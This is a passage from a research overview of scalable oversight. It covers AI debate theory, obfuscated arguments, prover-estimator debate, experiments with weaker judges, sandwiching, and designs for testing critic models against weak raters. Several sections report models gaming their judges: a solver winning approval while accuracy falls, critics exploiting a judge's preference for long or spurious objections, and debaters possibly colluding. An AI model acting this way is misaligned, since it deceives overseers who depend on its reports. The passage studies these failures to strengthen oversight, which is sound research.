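To make the argument precise, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program, *H*, that runs in polynomial time. This means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. They then ask which yes-or-no questions *H* could settle with different kinds of help:

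| What the judge receives | When the answer is "yes" | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | *H* accepts it | P |
| The question and evidence *x* | Some *x* makes *H* accept | NP |
| Evidence *x* and one critique *y* | Some *x* makes *H* accept whatever *y* is | Σ₂P |
| A debate whose length can grow with the question | The defender has a winning reply to everything the critic can say | PSPACE |

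A judge working alone can answer only what she can compute herself. With evidence, she can also confirm answers she could not have found, such as the factors of a large number. A critique helps with questions such as "Is there a program of under 100 lines that works on every input of this size?" The defender supplies a program, the critic supplies an input on which it fails, and the judge runs the program on that input. If the critic searches perfectly and finds no failing input, the program works.

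With many rounds, the judge can settle questions that depend on a long sequence of moves and replies, such as whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of turns. PSPACE is the set of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Each class in the table contains the one above it. Most computer scientists believe the classes are all different, but nobody has proved it.

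The theorem assumes both debaters play perfectly, which may take far more computing power than any real model has. It also assumes the judge applies her rules without error. For the result to apply to trained models, training would have to bring them close to perfect play and keep them there. Any evidence the models reveal must also be genuine. Irving and colleagues point out that two models cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin. They call the complexity classes analogies and don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

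### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tried debate with people as both debaters and judges, mainly on physics questions. Dishonest debaters gave evasive answers and exploited ambiguous wording, so the researchers changed the rules to stop them. One new rule let a debater question a saved copy of its opponent about what an earlier statement had meant. But the researchers found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false conclusion where both debaters know that something is wrong but neither can find the wrong step.

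Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a number of more than 600 digits. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater who claims that it is prime can split this into two claims, that it has no factor below some number *X* and that it has none above *X*. The honest debater knows that one of these must be false but can't tell which without making progress on factoring the number. Whichever half it challenges, its opponent can split that half again. Splitting worked for counting primes only because the critic could tell each time which half was wrong.

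The judge can't easily tell whether a long argument is sound by checking steps herself. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, checking 20 at random will find the error only 2% of the time. A sound argument of the same length looks almost identical to her, because in both cases one debater says the argument is probably right, the other says it contains an error somewhere, and the steps she checks are almost always fine.

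Barnes and Christiano don't think RSA-2048 itself would defeat debate, because the honest debater might convince the judge that factoring is so hard that failing to find a factor means little. But they believe a debater can build less recognisable versions of the problem for every physics question they studied. The debater picks a relevant subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It then assumes the subclaim and repeats the process. If its answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is only about one in a thousand. The debater doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, and its opponent may not know either.

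A defender of the storage service could make such an argument by dividing the claim that customers never receive each other's files into thousands of claims about individual components. A critic that had seen many similar designs fail might be confident that the service was unsafe but unable to name the component at fault.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would overturn it. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the class of questions the judge can answer through debate shrinks from PSPACE to MA. MA contains, roughly, the questions for which the judge could check a proof of manageable length with the help of random spot checks.

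Leike's rule of treating missing evidence as a flaw makes obfuscated arguments a less urgent problem for near-term uses, because developers can reject them, along with some sound arguments, and still get useful work from their models. Barnes and Christiano are less hopeful about how much useful work would remain, because they believe many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments small or robust enough to verify through debate.

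### Asking for probabilities instead of the wrong step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed *prover-estimator debate* so that the critic doesn't have to find the wrong step. The defender, called the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. The critic, called the estimator, only assigns probabilities to them:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is "yes".
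2. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims that together settle it, and the estimator gives probabilities for those.
3. The prover says whether the estimator's earlier probability was too high, too low or about right, and chooses one subclaim to pursue.
4. They repeat this until the subclaim is small enough for a person to judge.

At the last step the prover's reward is

*direction × (judge's verdict − estimator's probability),*

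where the verdict is 1 for true and 0 for false, and the direction is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Earlier rounds use the same rule, with the estimator's new probabilities in place of the judge's verdict, so the estimator also loses if its probabilities are inconsistent.

Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold, and neither side can tell which one is false. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true but can still reject the whole claim, because it predicts that exactly one is false. If the prover challenges one of the 90% estimates as too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an expected reward of 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Challenging the estimate as too high also gains nothing on average,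 so the prover can't benefit from a flaw that it can't locate.

#### The theorem and its stability condition

The theorem has one part for honest provers and another for all provers. Let *d* be the number of levels of splitting, and let *ρ* measure how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims. An honest prover that can answer every subclaim, and whose argument meets the stability condition, earns an expected reward of at least

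*1 ÷ ρᵈ⁺¹*

against any estimator. But for every prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that limits its average reward to

*(share of its answers that are correct) ÷ ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,*

where *η* is a small allowance for error. A prover can therefore come close to the honest reward only by being right almost all the time. The estimator needs more computing than the prover, but by a limited factor. The theorem establishes that such an estimator exists, and training would still have to find it.

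An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about its conclusion. If each subclaim's answer has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a *ρ × ε* chance of changing. When a conclusion needs ten subclaims to all be true, *ρ* is 10, because a 1% doubt about each can add up to a 10% doubt about the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a drug that two-thirds of studies found effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the drug lost its majority, so *ρ* is 4 however many studies there are. With two levels of splitting, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/64 when *ρ* is 4 and 1/1,000 when *ρ* is 10.

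The estimator can defeat a correct but unstable argument by rating every step as slightly doubtful. The theorem does not cover such arguments, so the method rejects some correct answers to avoid accepting false ones. This is a serious drawback for mathematical proofs in which every line has to hold. Software may do better if its defender can supply many overlapping tests, so that the result does not depend on any single one.

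The amount of computation required is another obstacle. The theorem's bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of *q × 2³ᵠ*, where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 128 for two subclaims and about 11 billion for ten, so a practical debate would have to split each claim into very few subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect their method to take less computation than checking the whole argument only when the argument is very stable. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 revision corrects this error.

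### When debaters know something the judge does not

Many experiments on debate have hidden information from the judge. In one by Irving and colleagues, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few of its pixels. With six pixels it was right 59.4% of the time, but this rose to 88.9% when two competing programs chose the pixels. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the debaters answered questions about a text and quoted evidence from it to the judge.

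*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises the studies that followed. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the judge could not see the passage under discussion, but helped less when the judge could. The same year, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a weaker judge saw the whole problem, and found little or no benefit. Part of the earlier success probably came from debaters quoting text that the judge could not see.

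That matters for the storage service because the engineers already have all its code but can't work out what forty components will do together. A debater can't close this gap in ability just by quoting a passage, so experiments in which the judge sees everything are more relevant.

#### Weaker judges that see the whole task

Elasky and colleagues tested such judges on programming contests and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. In the debates, a second copy then agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave its reasons. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct, and hidden tests or answers showed whether the judge was right. For comparison, the researchers also had judges decide after hearing only the proposer. The gains below are in points out of 100, on a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and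 incorrect solutions:

| Debaters | Judge | Solved alone by debater / judge | Gain from the critic | Judge checked for itself, without → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
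| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the last two, though a simpler prompt reduced the gain in the first row to 7.3 points. In the successful pairings, the critic recognised wrong solutions better than the judge could alone, and the judge kept checking the solution for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion without testing it. With only five pairings, it is still a hypothesis that these differences explain the results. The size of the gap in ability doesn't explain them, since the two largest gaps are in rows where debate worked.

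Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. In the successful pairings, judges who read only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who read the full debate 94–99% of the time. One critique therefore gave almost all the benefit, which seems to contradict the theory that more rounds settle harder questions. The tasks may explain this, since a critic can often refute a contest program with one failing input, just as a single multiplication refuted the claim about primes. The experiment didn't include disputes that needed many rounds to narrow. It also used models that weren't trained to debate, and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether rebuttals would help during training.

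#### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked human judges to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. The debaters had no access to the right answers, so their advantage over the judges was what the model already knew. About half of the judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

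People chose correctly 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. When they questioned a single model that argued for one of the statements, their accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Opposition between models seems to have helped, but accuracy after the debate was only 7.6 points above the 50% expected from guessing. Many of the disputes were about facts, such as what happened in an accident, and a judge who can't look up a fact has to decide which debater sounds more reliable.

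Debate was less dependable with language models as judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

### Training debaters against a weaker judge

Training can teach models what persuades a particular judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported an early positive result, but its judge again could not see the source text. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on difficult mathematics problems that the judge could read in full.

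Both debaters were the same model, from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, which alternately wrote solutions and criticised them. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed. It voted eight times on whether each final answer was right. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The model's accuracy on the problems started slightly below the judge's, which was about 67%, and soon passed it. The researchers used the known answers only to measure the results.

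When the solver was trained without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers eventually fell. The solver had learned to win approval without being right, much as Wen and colleagues' models had with human raters. With a critic, the judge largely kept its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer. The critic also raised the solver's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, closing about 45% of the gap to the 77.3% reached by a model trained directly on the known answers. Accuracy then stayed near its peak, which is more useful in practice because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

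This success depended on limiting how much the critic could write. Without a limit, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long critiques. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that such limits also keep a critic from explaining complicated points. They think that without a restriction of this kind, debate training will probably produce critics that exploit the judge. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

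An even weaker judge was easier to exploit, but letting the solver reply to the critique made up for this. Rebuttals may therefore help more in training, where a critic has time to learn what misleads the judge, than they did in Elasky and colleagues' tests.

#### As the gap widens

Kenton and colleagues tested judges somewhat weaker than the debaters. To estimate what happens with larger gaps, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had many pairs of models play four oversight games. They gave each model separate Elo ratings, as used in chess, for its play as the overseer and as the system being overseen. They compared these with a general Elo rating based on people's preferences between chatbots.

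On a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better at judging debates but no better at winning them. This is encouraging because it suggests that more persuasive debaters won't necessarily cancel out a judge's improvement. However, debaters showed no improvement partly because each one faces an opponent. On one other set of questions, more capable models were hardly better even as judges.

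Engels and colleagues also considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each work 72% of the time succeed together only about 52% of the time. For a total gap of 400 points in general Elo, they estimated that the best chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in the other three games. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%. Success rates fell further when the system being overseen was stronger.

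Debate did best of the four, but it would still fail almost half the time at that gap. The estimate extrapolates from trends fitted to particular games and assumes that the debaters oppose each other. If both preferred the same wrong answer, they could cooperate to mislead the judge.

### The step left for the judge

In the storage service, debate might narrow the question about the upgrade failure to whether one machine rereads its directory listing before it sends a file. An engineer who could never follow all forty components could check that in a log. She could then confirm the flaw and reward the critic for reporting it. Debate can therefore train a critic on flaws that a rater couldn't confirm from a single critique.

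But she has to be right about the log, and her average accuracy on such questions can be misleading because the debaters help choose which one she faces. Suppose she would get 1% of possible final questions wrong, and a dishonest debater can steer the dispute towards any of 100 of them. If her errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that she would get at least one of those 100 questions wrong. A debater trained against her for long enough may learn to find that question.

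*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) offers some evidence, from experiments without debate, that the judge's reliability matters. Wang trained a very small model on school mathematics with another model's approval as the only reward. With a weak judge, approval of the model's answers to test problems rose from 68% to 100% while their accuracy fell from 33% to 9%. With a better judge from the same family, approval rose only from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%. In two planned comparisons, the judge with the larger advantage over the model was fooled sooner, so the size of that advantage alone doesn't explain how quickly a model learns to exploit a judge. However, Wang had only 12 pairings of models and judges and could not formally separate the effect of the advantage from that of the judge's accuracy.

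Using several judges may help if they make different mistakes. When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. None of their methods for combining language models' verdicts gave a significant improvement, even with more judges. When similar judges discussed a case, a minority that started with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority that started with the wrong answer corrected it.

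The critic is still rewarded for persuading the judge, so it may gain nothing by raising the upgrade failure if the argument about it ends at a step the engineer can't check.

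## Experiments that could test generalisation

A critic rewarded for persuading a judge might still learn to report flaws like the upgrade failure, and an experiment should be able to test whether it does. Designing one is hard because researchers need a list of known flaws to score a critic, and the question is about flaws that nobody can confirm.

Researchers can test generalisation by deliberately limiting what raters can confirm. For example, the raters who train a critic might have ten minutes for each program and be unable to run code, while the researchers keep a hidden test suite. Many ordinary bugs would then be beyond the raters, but the researchers could still check whether the critic reports them.

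### Sandwiching

Sandwiching goes back to a 2021 proposal by Cotra. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned it into an experimental method. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from experts or anything experts have written. The experts only grade the result.

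In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give good medical advice. They can ask it the same question in several ways or demand reasons, but they cannot consult a doctor or a textbook. They stop when they are convinced the advice is sound, and clinicians then judge whether it is. The researchers use the clinicians' verdict to improve the method and run it again. They want a method that works the first time, because nobody could grade a superhuman output afterwards.

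Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version with multiple-choice questions, which participants could discuss with a language model before answering. One set of questions came from specialised exams. The other was about stories of around 5,000 words, too long to read in the five minutes allowed for each question.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
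| Model alone, with its best prompt | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than people alone or the model alone, but they were overconfident. At the maximum confidence of 99%, their combined votes were right 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the stories. They sometimes accepted the model's false claims because the claims sounded plausible and they knew too little to check them.

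The researchers showed participants the correct answer after each question, which helped them learn which strategies worked. People supervising superhuman outputs would not get that help. The researchers also excluded one of the five participants in each of the two groups, because both did better alone than the model did. That was reasonable, since the model was not sandwiched for them, but it shows that the limit depends on the individual rater, so researchers have to measure it.

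### A design with deliberately weak raters

Bowman and colleagues had non-experts answer questions with a model's help, but did not train a critic. To test critics, researchers would instead have the non-experts rate critiques, then train a critic on those ratings.

Researchers could start with several thousand model-written programs that fail a hidden test. Because the failure doesn't show why a program is wrong, specialists would find the smallest change that makes each program pass and record the flaw it removes as the reference. The researchers would also need programs that pass every test, so that they can count false alarms.

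#### Sorting the flaws

The next step is to find out which flaws the weak raters can confirm. Some raters see the specialist's description of a real flaw, and others see an equally detailed description of a flaw that does not exist. Without the false descriptions, a rater who accepted every description would seem able to confirm every real flaw.

Suppose raters accept a true description of a shared-list bug 90% of the time and a false description of the same program 15% of the time. They can confirm that bug. If they accept a true description of a race condition 50% of the time and a false one 45% of the time, they are close to guessing, and the race condition is beyond what they can reliably check.

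Whether weak raters can confirm a flaw depends on what a comment may contain, since a failing test can make an obscure bug easy to confirm. Researchers should therefore set the rules for comments before sorting flaws into confirmable and unconfirmable, for instance by allowing 150 words and no runnable code. After training, they should repeat the sorting with the critics' own comments. If a critic's explanation lets weak raters confirm a flaw that was sorted as unconfirmable, the explanation is useful, but the flaw no longer tests generalisation beyond what the raters can confirm.

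Raters' expectations can also move the limit. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had clinicians assess a model's answers to medical questions. Partway through, they told the clinicians that the model got most of these questions wrong. One clinician's agreement with the model fell from 69.1% to 57.6%, while the others' barely changed. The weak raters should therefore get the same instructions during sorting and training.

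#### The critics to compare

The researchers then prepare three critics from the same underlying model:

- The **untrained critic** only has a prompt asking for a critique.
- The **limited critic** trains on flaws that weak raters can confirm, with those raters' ratings as its reward.
- The **full critic** trains on the same number of flaws from both sides of the limit. The specialists' descriptions determine its reward.

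All three review new programs whose flaws are above the weak raters' limit. The researchers can then calculate a recovered share, much as Hase and colleagues did for question-answering models:

*(limited − untrained) ÷ (full − untrained).*

Suppose the untrained critic reports 40% of these flaws, the limited critic 52% and the full critic 60%. The recovered share is (52 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.6, so training on confirmable flaws gave the critic 60% of the improvement it would have gained from training on the harder flaws too.

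A share near 1 would mean that the raters' limit hardly mattered, and a share near 0 would mean that practice below the limit barely helped above it. As in Hase and colleagues' experiments, the share means little if the full critic is barely better than the untrained one.

The experiment also has to be large. If the three recalls are treated as independent estimates, the 95% interval around 0.6 runs from about 0.3 to 0.9 with 500 test flaws, and from about 0.5 to 0.7 with 5,000. Testing the critics on the same flaws should narrow the interval, because some flaws are hard for all of them.

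A fourth critic could test whether training on weak raters' ratings makes a critic less likely to report real flaws. It would train on flaws from both sides of the limit, all rated by weak raters, with their mistaken rejections included. If its recall on the hard flaws were 34%, its recovered share would be (34 − 40) ÷ 20 = −0.3, meaning that training had made it worse at reporting these flaws than the untrained critic.

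A critic can find more bugs simply by writing more, so the researchers should adjust each critic until all of them raise false alarms at the same rate, perhaps one for every two correct programs, and then compare their recall. Since tests can miss bugs, specialists should check a sample of the supposed false alarms. Every critic should also get the same amount of computing for each review, and the trained critics should get the same amount of training.

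#### Recall at increasing distances

An average can hide what matters most to the manager, whose storage service may be far above any limit that researchers can test. The researchers can measure a flaw's distance above the limit by how much more help raters need before they can confirm it. The table gives two invented results for the limited critic:

| Help raters need to confirm the flaw | Untrained | Full | Limited, result A | Limited, result B |
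|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the code | 50% | 70% | 62% | 70% |
| Running the code for an hour | 40% | 60% | 52% | 54% |
| A specialist's help for a day | 30% | 50% | 42% | 32% |
| Average | 40% | 60% | 52% | 52% |

The recovered share averages 0.6 in both results. In result A it is 0.6 at every distance, which would support the hope that critics remain useful at greater distances. In result B it falls from 1.0 to 0.7 to 0.1, so a developer should expect the training to help little on still harder flaws. The full critic's recall also falls as flaws get harder to detect, so falling recall would not be a bad sign by itself.

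A sudden drop just above the limit would be more worrying than a gradual one, because it would suggest that the critic had learned to report what raters accept. The researchers could then tell the critic that its reader is a specialist with a whole day to check each comment. If it reported flaws it had left out before, without raising more false alarms, it had probably been detecting them already. But even result A would not show which of the two reporting policies the critic follows on flaws that the researchers' oracle misses.

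#### Adding critiques of critiques and debate

The same design can test methods that help the raters. In one added arm, a weak rater reads a second model's assessment of each critique before rating it. In another, the critic debates a model that defends the program, and the rater picks the winner. Researchers then train a new critic on the ratings from each arm.

The researchers should test these critics on the original flaws, sorted by what *unaided* raters could confirm. If they sorted the flaws again for each arm, a method that helped raters confirm more flaws would face a harder test than one that didn't. If the limited critic's recall rose from 52% to 56% when debates supplied its training ratings, the recovered share would rise from 0.6 to 0.8. To check whether the extra effort caused the improvement, a control group should spend the same total effort on ordinary ratings and combine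 them by vote.

The arm with critiques of critiques should include comments that reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Recchia and colleagues asked programmers to explain what was wrong with arguments about short programs. An expert's explanation matched the reference explanation 59.6% of the time when the argument reached the wrong verdict, but only 26.4% of the time when it reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning. An assistant that helps weak raters only with wrong verdicts would leave them poorly equipped to deal with faulty reasoning behind right ones.

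The researchers also have to avoid using the oracle to improve an arm before the final test. If they look at the hidden tests to decide when to stop training or how long a debate may run, they are using help they would not have with a superhuman output. They could make those decisions on one set of tasks and not consult the oracle for another set until the final test.

### Parts that researchers have already run

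The 2026 debate experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues comes closest to this design, because it compared training with a mostly weaker judge to training on the known answers. But the researchers measured the accuracy of solutions and did not sort errors by whether the judge could confirm them. The whole gain from the critic could therefore have come from errors that the judge recognised once the critic pointed them out.

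Sun and colleagues varied the distance between training and test problems, but they measured it by competition difficulty level, which may not match what a rater can confirm. McAleese and colleagues' competition experiment had hidden tests and hurried raters, but it did not include a critic trained on such problems. Kong and colleagues trained their critic on judgements from experts instead of weak raters.

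Recchia and colleagues tested models on error detection without training them, but they found several tasks on which one model clearly did worse than a second, and the second did worse than human experts or the best model. Researchers could use the weakest model as the non-expert on these tasks and run many sandwiching experiments without recruiting people. None of these studies compared a critic trained below a measured confirmation limit with one trained on both sides of it.

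### Where the right answers could come from

The design needs an oracle stronger than the weak raters, and each candidate has its own main confound:

| Source of truth | What it can establish | Main confound |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | A program fails on a particular input | The model may have seen the problem and its common mistakes |
| Formal proof checker | A formal argument proves a formal statement | The formal argument may differ from the written one |
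| Game engine | A recommended move loses | Few other subjects have such exact rules |
| Bugs disclosed after the model's training cutoff | Old code had a particular flaw | The model may already know about similar flaws |
| Experts' annotations | Experts consider a particular step wrong | Experts overlook errors and disagree |

Hidden tests are the cheapest option for code. Researchers can reduce contamination by writing new problems, but they should check that the task description requires everything the tests check. Otherwise they will blame critics for missing flaws that no reader could have recognised, as may have happened in much of Dong's study.

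Chess would give researchers more control over difficulty. A model would recommend a move and explain it, a critic would object, and beginners with a minute to think would rate the objection. Computers have solved positions with seven or fewer pieces, so the researchers would know which moves lose in them. They could keep generating new positions, and could measure how far each problem is beyond the beginners' ability by how many moves pass before a beginner can see the loss. But a chess critic can support its objection with a sequence of moves, and a critic of a rent subsidy has no equivalent way to show what the policy would do, so good transfer in chess would be weak evidence about policy analysis.

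#### Bugs that come to light later

Researchers could also freeze a critic, wait for people to disclose new bugs in old software, and then give the critic the code as it stood before each fix. The critic could not have read about those bugs, although it might have read many reports of similar ones. The researchers would have to remove clues such as later comments in the code. As in the recall test of the Codex reviewer, the critic might also correctly report a bug that is not on the list of disclosed bugs.

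This approach can also test the critic against future failures. The critic reviews the storage service today, the company keeps the reports unopened, and engineers compare them with the failures that occur over the next five years. Some of those failures may come from flaws that nobody could have confirmed when the critic reported them. This is the only design here that directly tests whether the critic can find such flaws, but it is slow, and many reports may never be confirmed or refuted. A company would also need a good reason to leave possible warnings unopened, so it might have to limit the test to software it no longer uses.

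#### Errors that experts have marked

Recchia and colleagues collected expert-marked errors in medicine, mathematics, science, law, programming and Lojban, an artificial language with a precise grammar. The errors came from several sources. GPT-4 made the medical errors by itself. For the science questions, it drafted wrong solutions, and experts revised most of them to make the errors subtler. The researchers asked for errors that would fool a non-expert with a calculator and time to search the internet.

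Those science solutions suit the design well, because the experts tried to plant flaws that they could find but non-experts could not. Researchers would still have to test whether the experts succeeded. The solutions would be less useful for studying natural flaws, since the experts chose which flaws to plant.

The medical set has natural flaws but a less reliable oracle. Two clinicians answered each of 319 questions, taking a median of 29 minutes per question, and Recchia and colleagues excluded the 97 questions where neither chose the official answer. On the rest, a clinician could tell whether the model's solution was correct only 57.7% of the time, and almost all the models tested did better. If a critic knows more than the expert who marked the errors, some of its apparent false alarms will be errors that the expert missed.

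Lojban may be the best place to start. A single expert classified sentences from arguments about its grammar correctly 92.3% of the time, and every model did substantially worse. Few people know the language, so it would be easy to find weak raters. Expert judgement is still an imperfect oracle. Two experienced speakers reviewed 1,938 sentences and disagreed about whether 308 of them had a problem. They also disagreed about whether 18 of the 48 underlying questions had a correct answer.

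### What weak raters cannot imitate

Even a perfect oracle would leave two confounds, both of which come from making the confirmation limit artificially low.

Somebody understands most of the flaws above it. A race condition may baffle a contractor who can only read code, but specialists have published many explanations of race conditions, and the critic's underlying model was probably trained on them. Training on simpler bugs could draw out that knowledge and produce a high recovered share. Subtracting the untrained critic's recall does not solve the problem, because knowledge that training draws out still counts as improvement. No such explanations exist for a flaw that nobody has understood.

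Researchers could reduce this confound by training a small model from scratch on text that never discusses race conditions. If weak ratings on other bugs then helped it work out race conditions for itself, that would be much stronger evidence of transfer. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a small model might be unable to do this however it was trained. Researchers could also use flaws that coding agents accidentally introduce into new software and that a simulator exposes. Nobody would have written about those particular flaws, though the model might still know the general pattern.

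Weak raters may also make different mistakes from capable people facing something too complex. A hurried contractor skips a long function and knows he has skipped it, while a beginner may misunderstand it and feel confident. A small model acting as rater may score the longest critique highest, as Kenton and colleagues' judge did. The engineers responsible for the storage service have time and expertise, but they lose track of how forty components interact. A critic could learn different habits from each of these raters.

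Running the experiment with several kinds of weak rater would show how much the result depends on the choice of rater. If the recovered share were 0.6 with hurried programmers, 0.5 with beginners and 0.6 with small models, we could reasonably expect a similar share with the engineers. If it were 0.6, 0.1 and −0.2, the results would vary too much to predict the share for any other group.

### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

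In October 2026 OpenAI released mathematical work that looks well suited to testing critics. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced an unreleased model's results on open problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a formal version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

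The manuscripts have advantages over benchmark proofs. Their flaws are natural, and because the problems were open, the critic is less likely to have seen a solution in pre-training. Many of the manuscripts are also hard for specialists to judge. Infobae mentions a mathematician who could not understand the one about one of his favourite problems. Mathematics graduates could serve as the weak raters, with the Lean proofs and later corrections as the oracle.

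OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that earlier versions of corrected manuscripts would stay public. Researchers could therefore test critics on the uncorrected text.

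Counting the shared sign error once and assuming one flaw in each revised manuscript, there are 15 flaws, which is still too few for a precise test. If a critic found nine of them, its recall would be 60%, with a 95% interval from about 32% to 84%. An experiment that small could not distinguish the untrained, limited and full critics in the earlier example. Some of the 15 flaws are only problems with citations or wording, which weak raters might easily confirm.

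#### A valid formal proof beside a different written one

Using the Lean proofs as an oracle is less straightforward than it appears. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge studied OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns equations for fluid motion. The team found that the Lean proof did not match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

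Suppose a written proof has a gap, but a Lean proof reaches the same theorem by another route. A critic that reports the gap is right about the written proof. If researchers treat the Lean proof as evidence that the written one is sound, they will count the report as a false alarm. To avoid this error, they would have to match the formal steps to the written ones, which takes specialists' time, or score only objections that the theorem itself is false.

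More than half of the main results had no formal proof, and these may be more useful for testing critics in the long run. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to add more formal proofs. Researchers could record critics' objections to the remaining manuscripts now and score those objections as mathematicians and proof checkers settle each case. The manuscripts formalised first may be unusually clear or important, so early scores might not apply to the rest.

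Unsuccessful attempts would supply more flaws. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model, and Sutherland wants the company to disclose which ones the model failed to solve. If OpenAI also released the failed proofs, researchers might have hundreds of natural flaws of similar difficulty. They would need specialists to describe what was wrong with each proof.

### Consistency checks where there is no oracle

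Some work has no oracle yet. On 26 October OpenAI claimed that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in physics. Hindustan Times reports that the company was withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. A critic could review such a proof, but nobody could calculate the critic's recall without knowing which errors the proof contains.

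Researchers can still check whether the critic's claims contradict each other. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed consistency checks in 2023 as a way to evaluate superhuman models. The evaluator asks a model related questions whose answers must be consistent. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

Suppose a critic gives a 20% chance that the storage service will ever send one customer's file to another. Asked separately, it gives a 35% chance that this will happen during an upgrade. The first probability already includes failures during upgrades, so the second can't be higher. An engineer can spot this inconsistency without understanding any of the forty components.

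Other checks change the work in ways that should not affect the verdict. Researchers can rename a program's variables, reorder its independent functions, or rewrite a proof in different notation. If the critic calls one version sound and the other flawed in 12% of such pairs, at least 6% of its individual verdicts are wrong. The true error rate may be far higher, because the critic could give the same wrong verdict on both versions.

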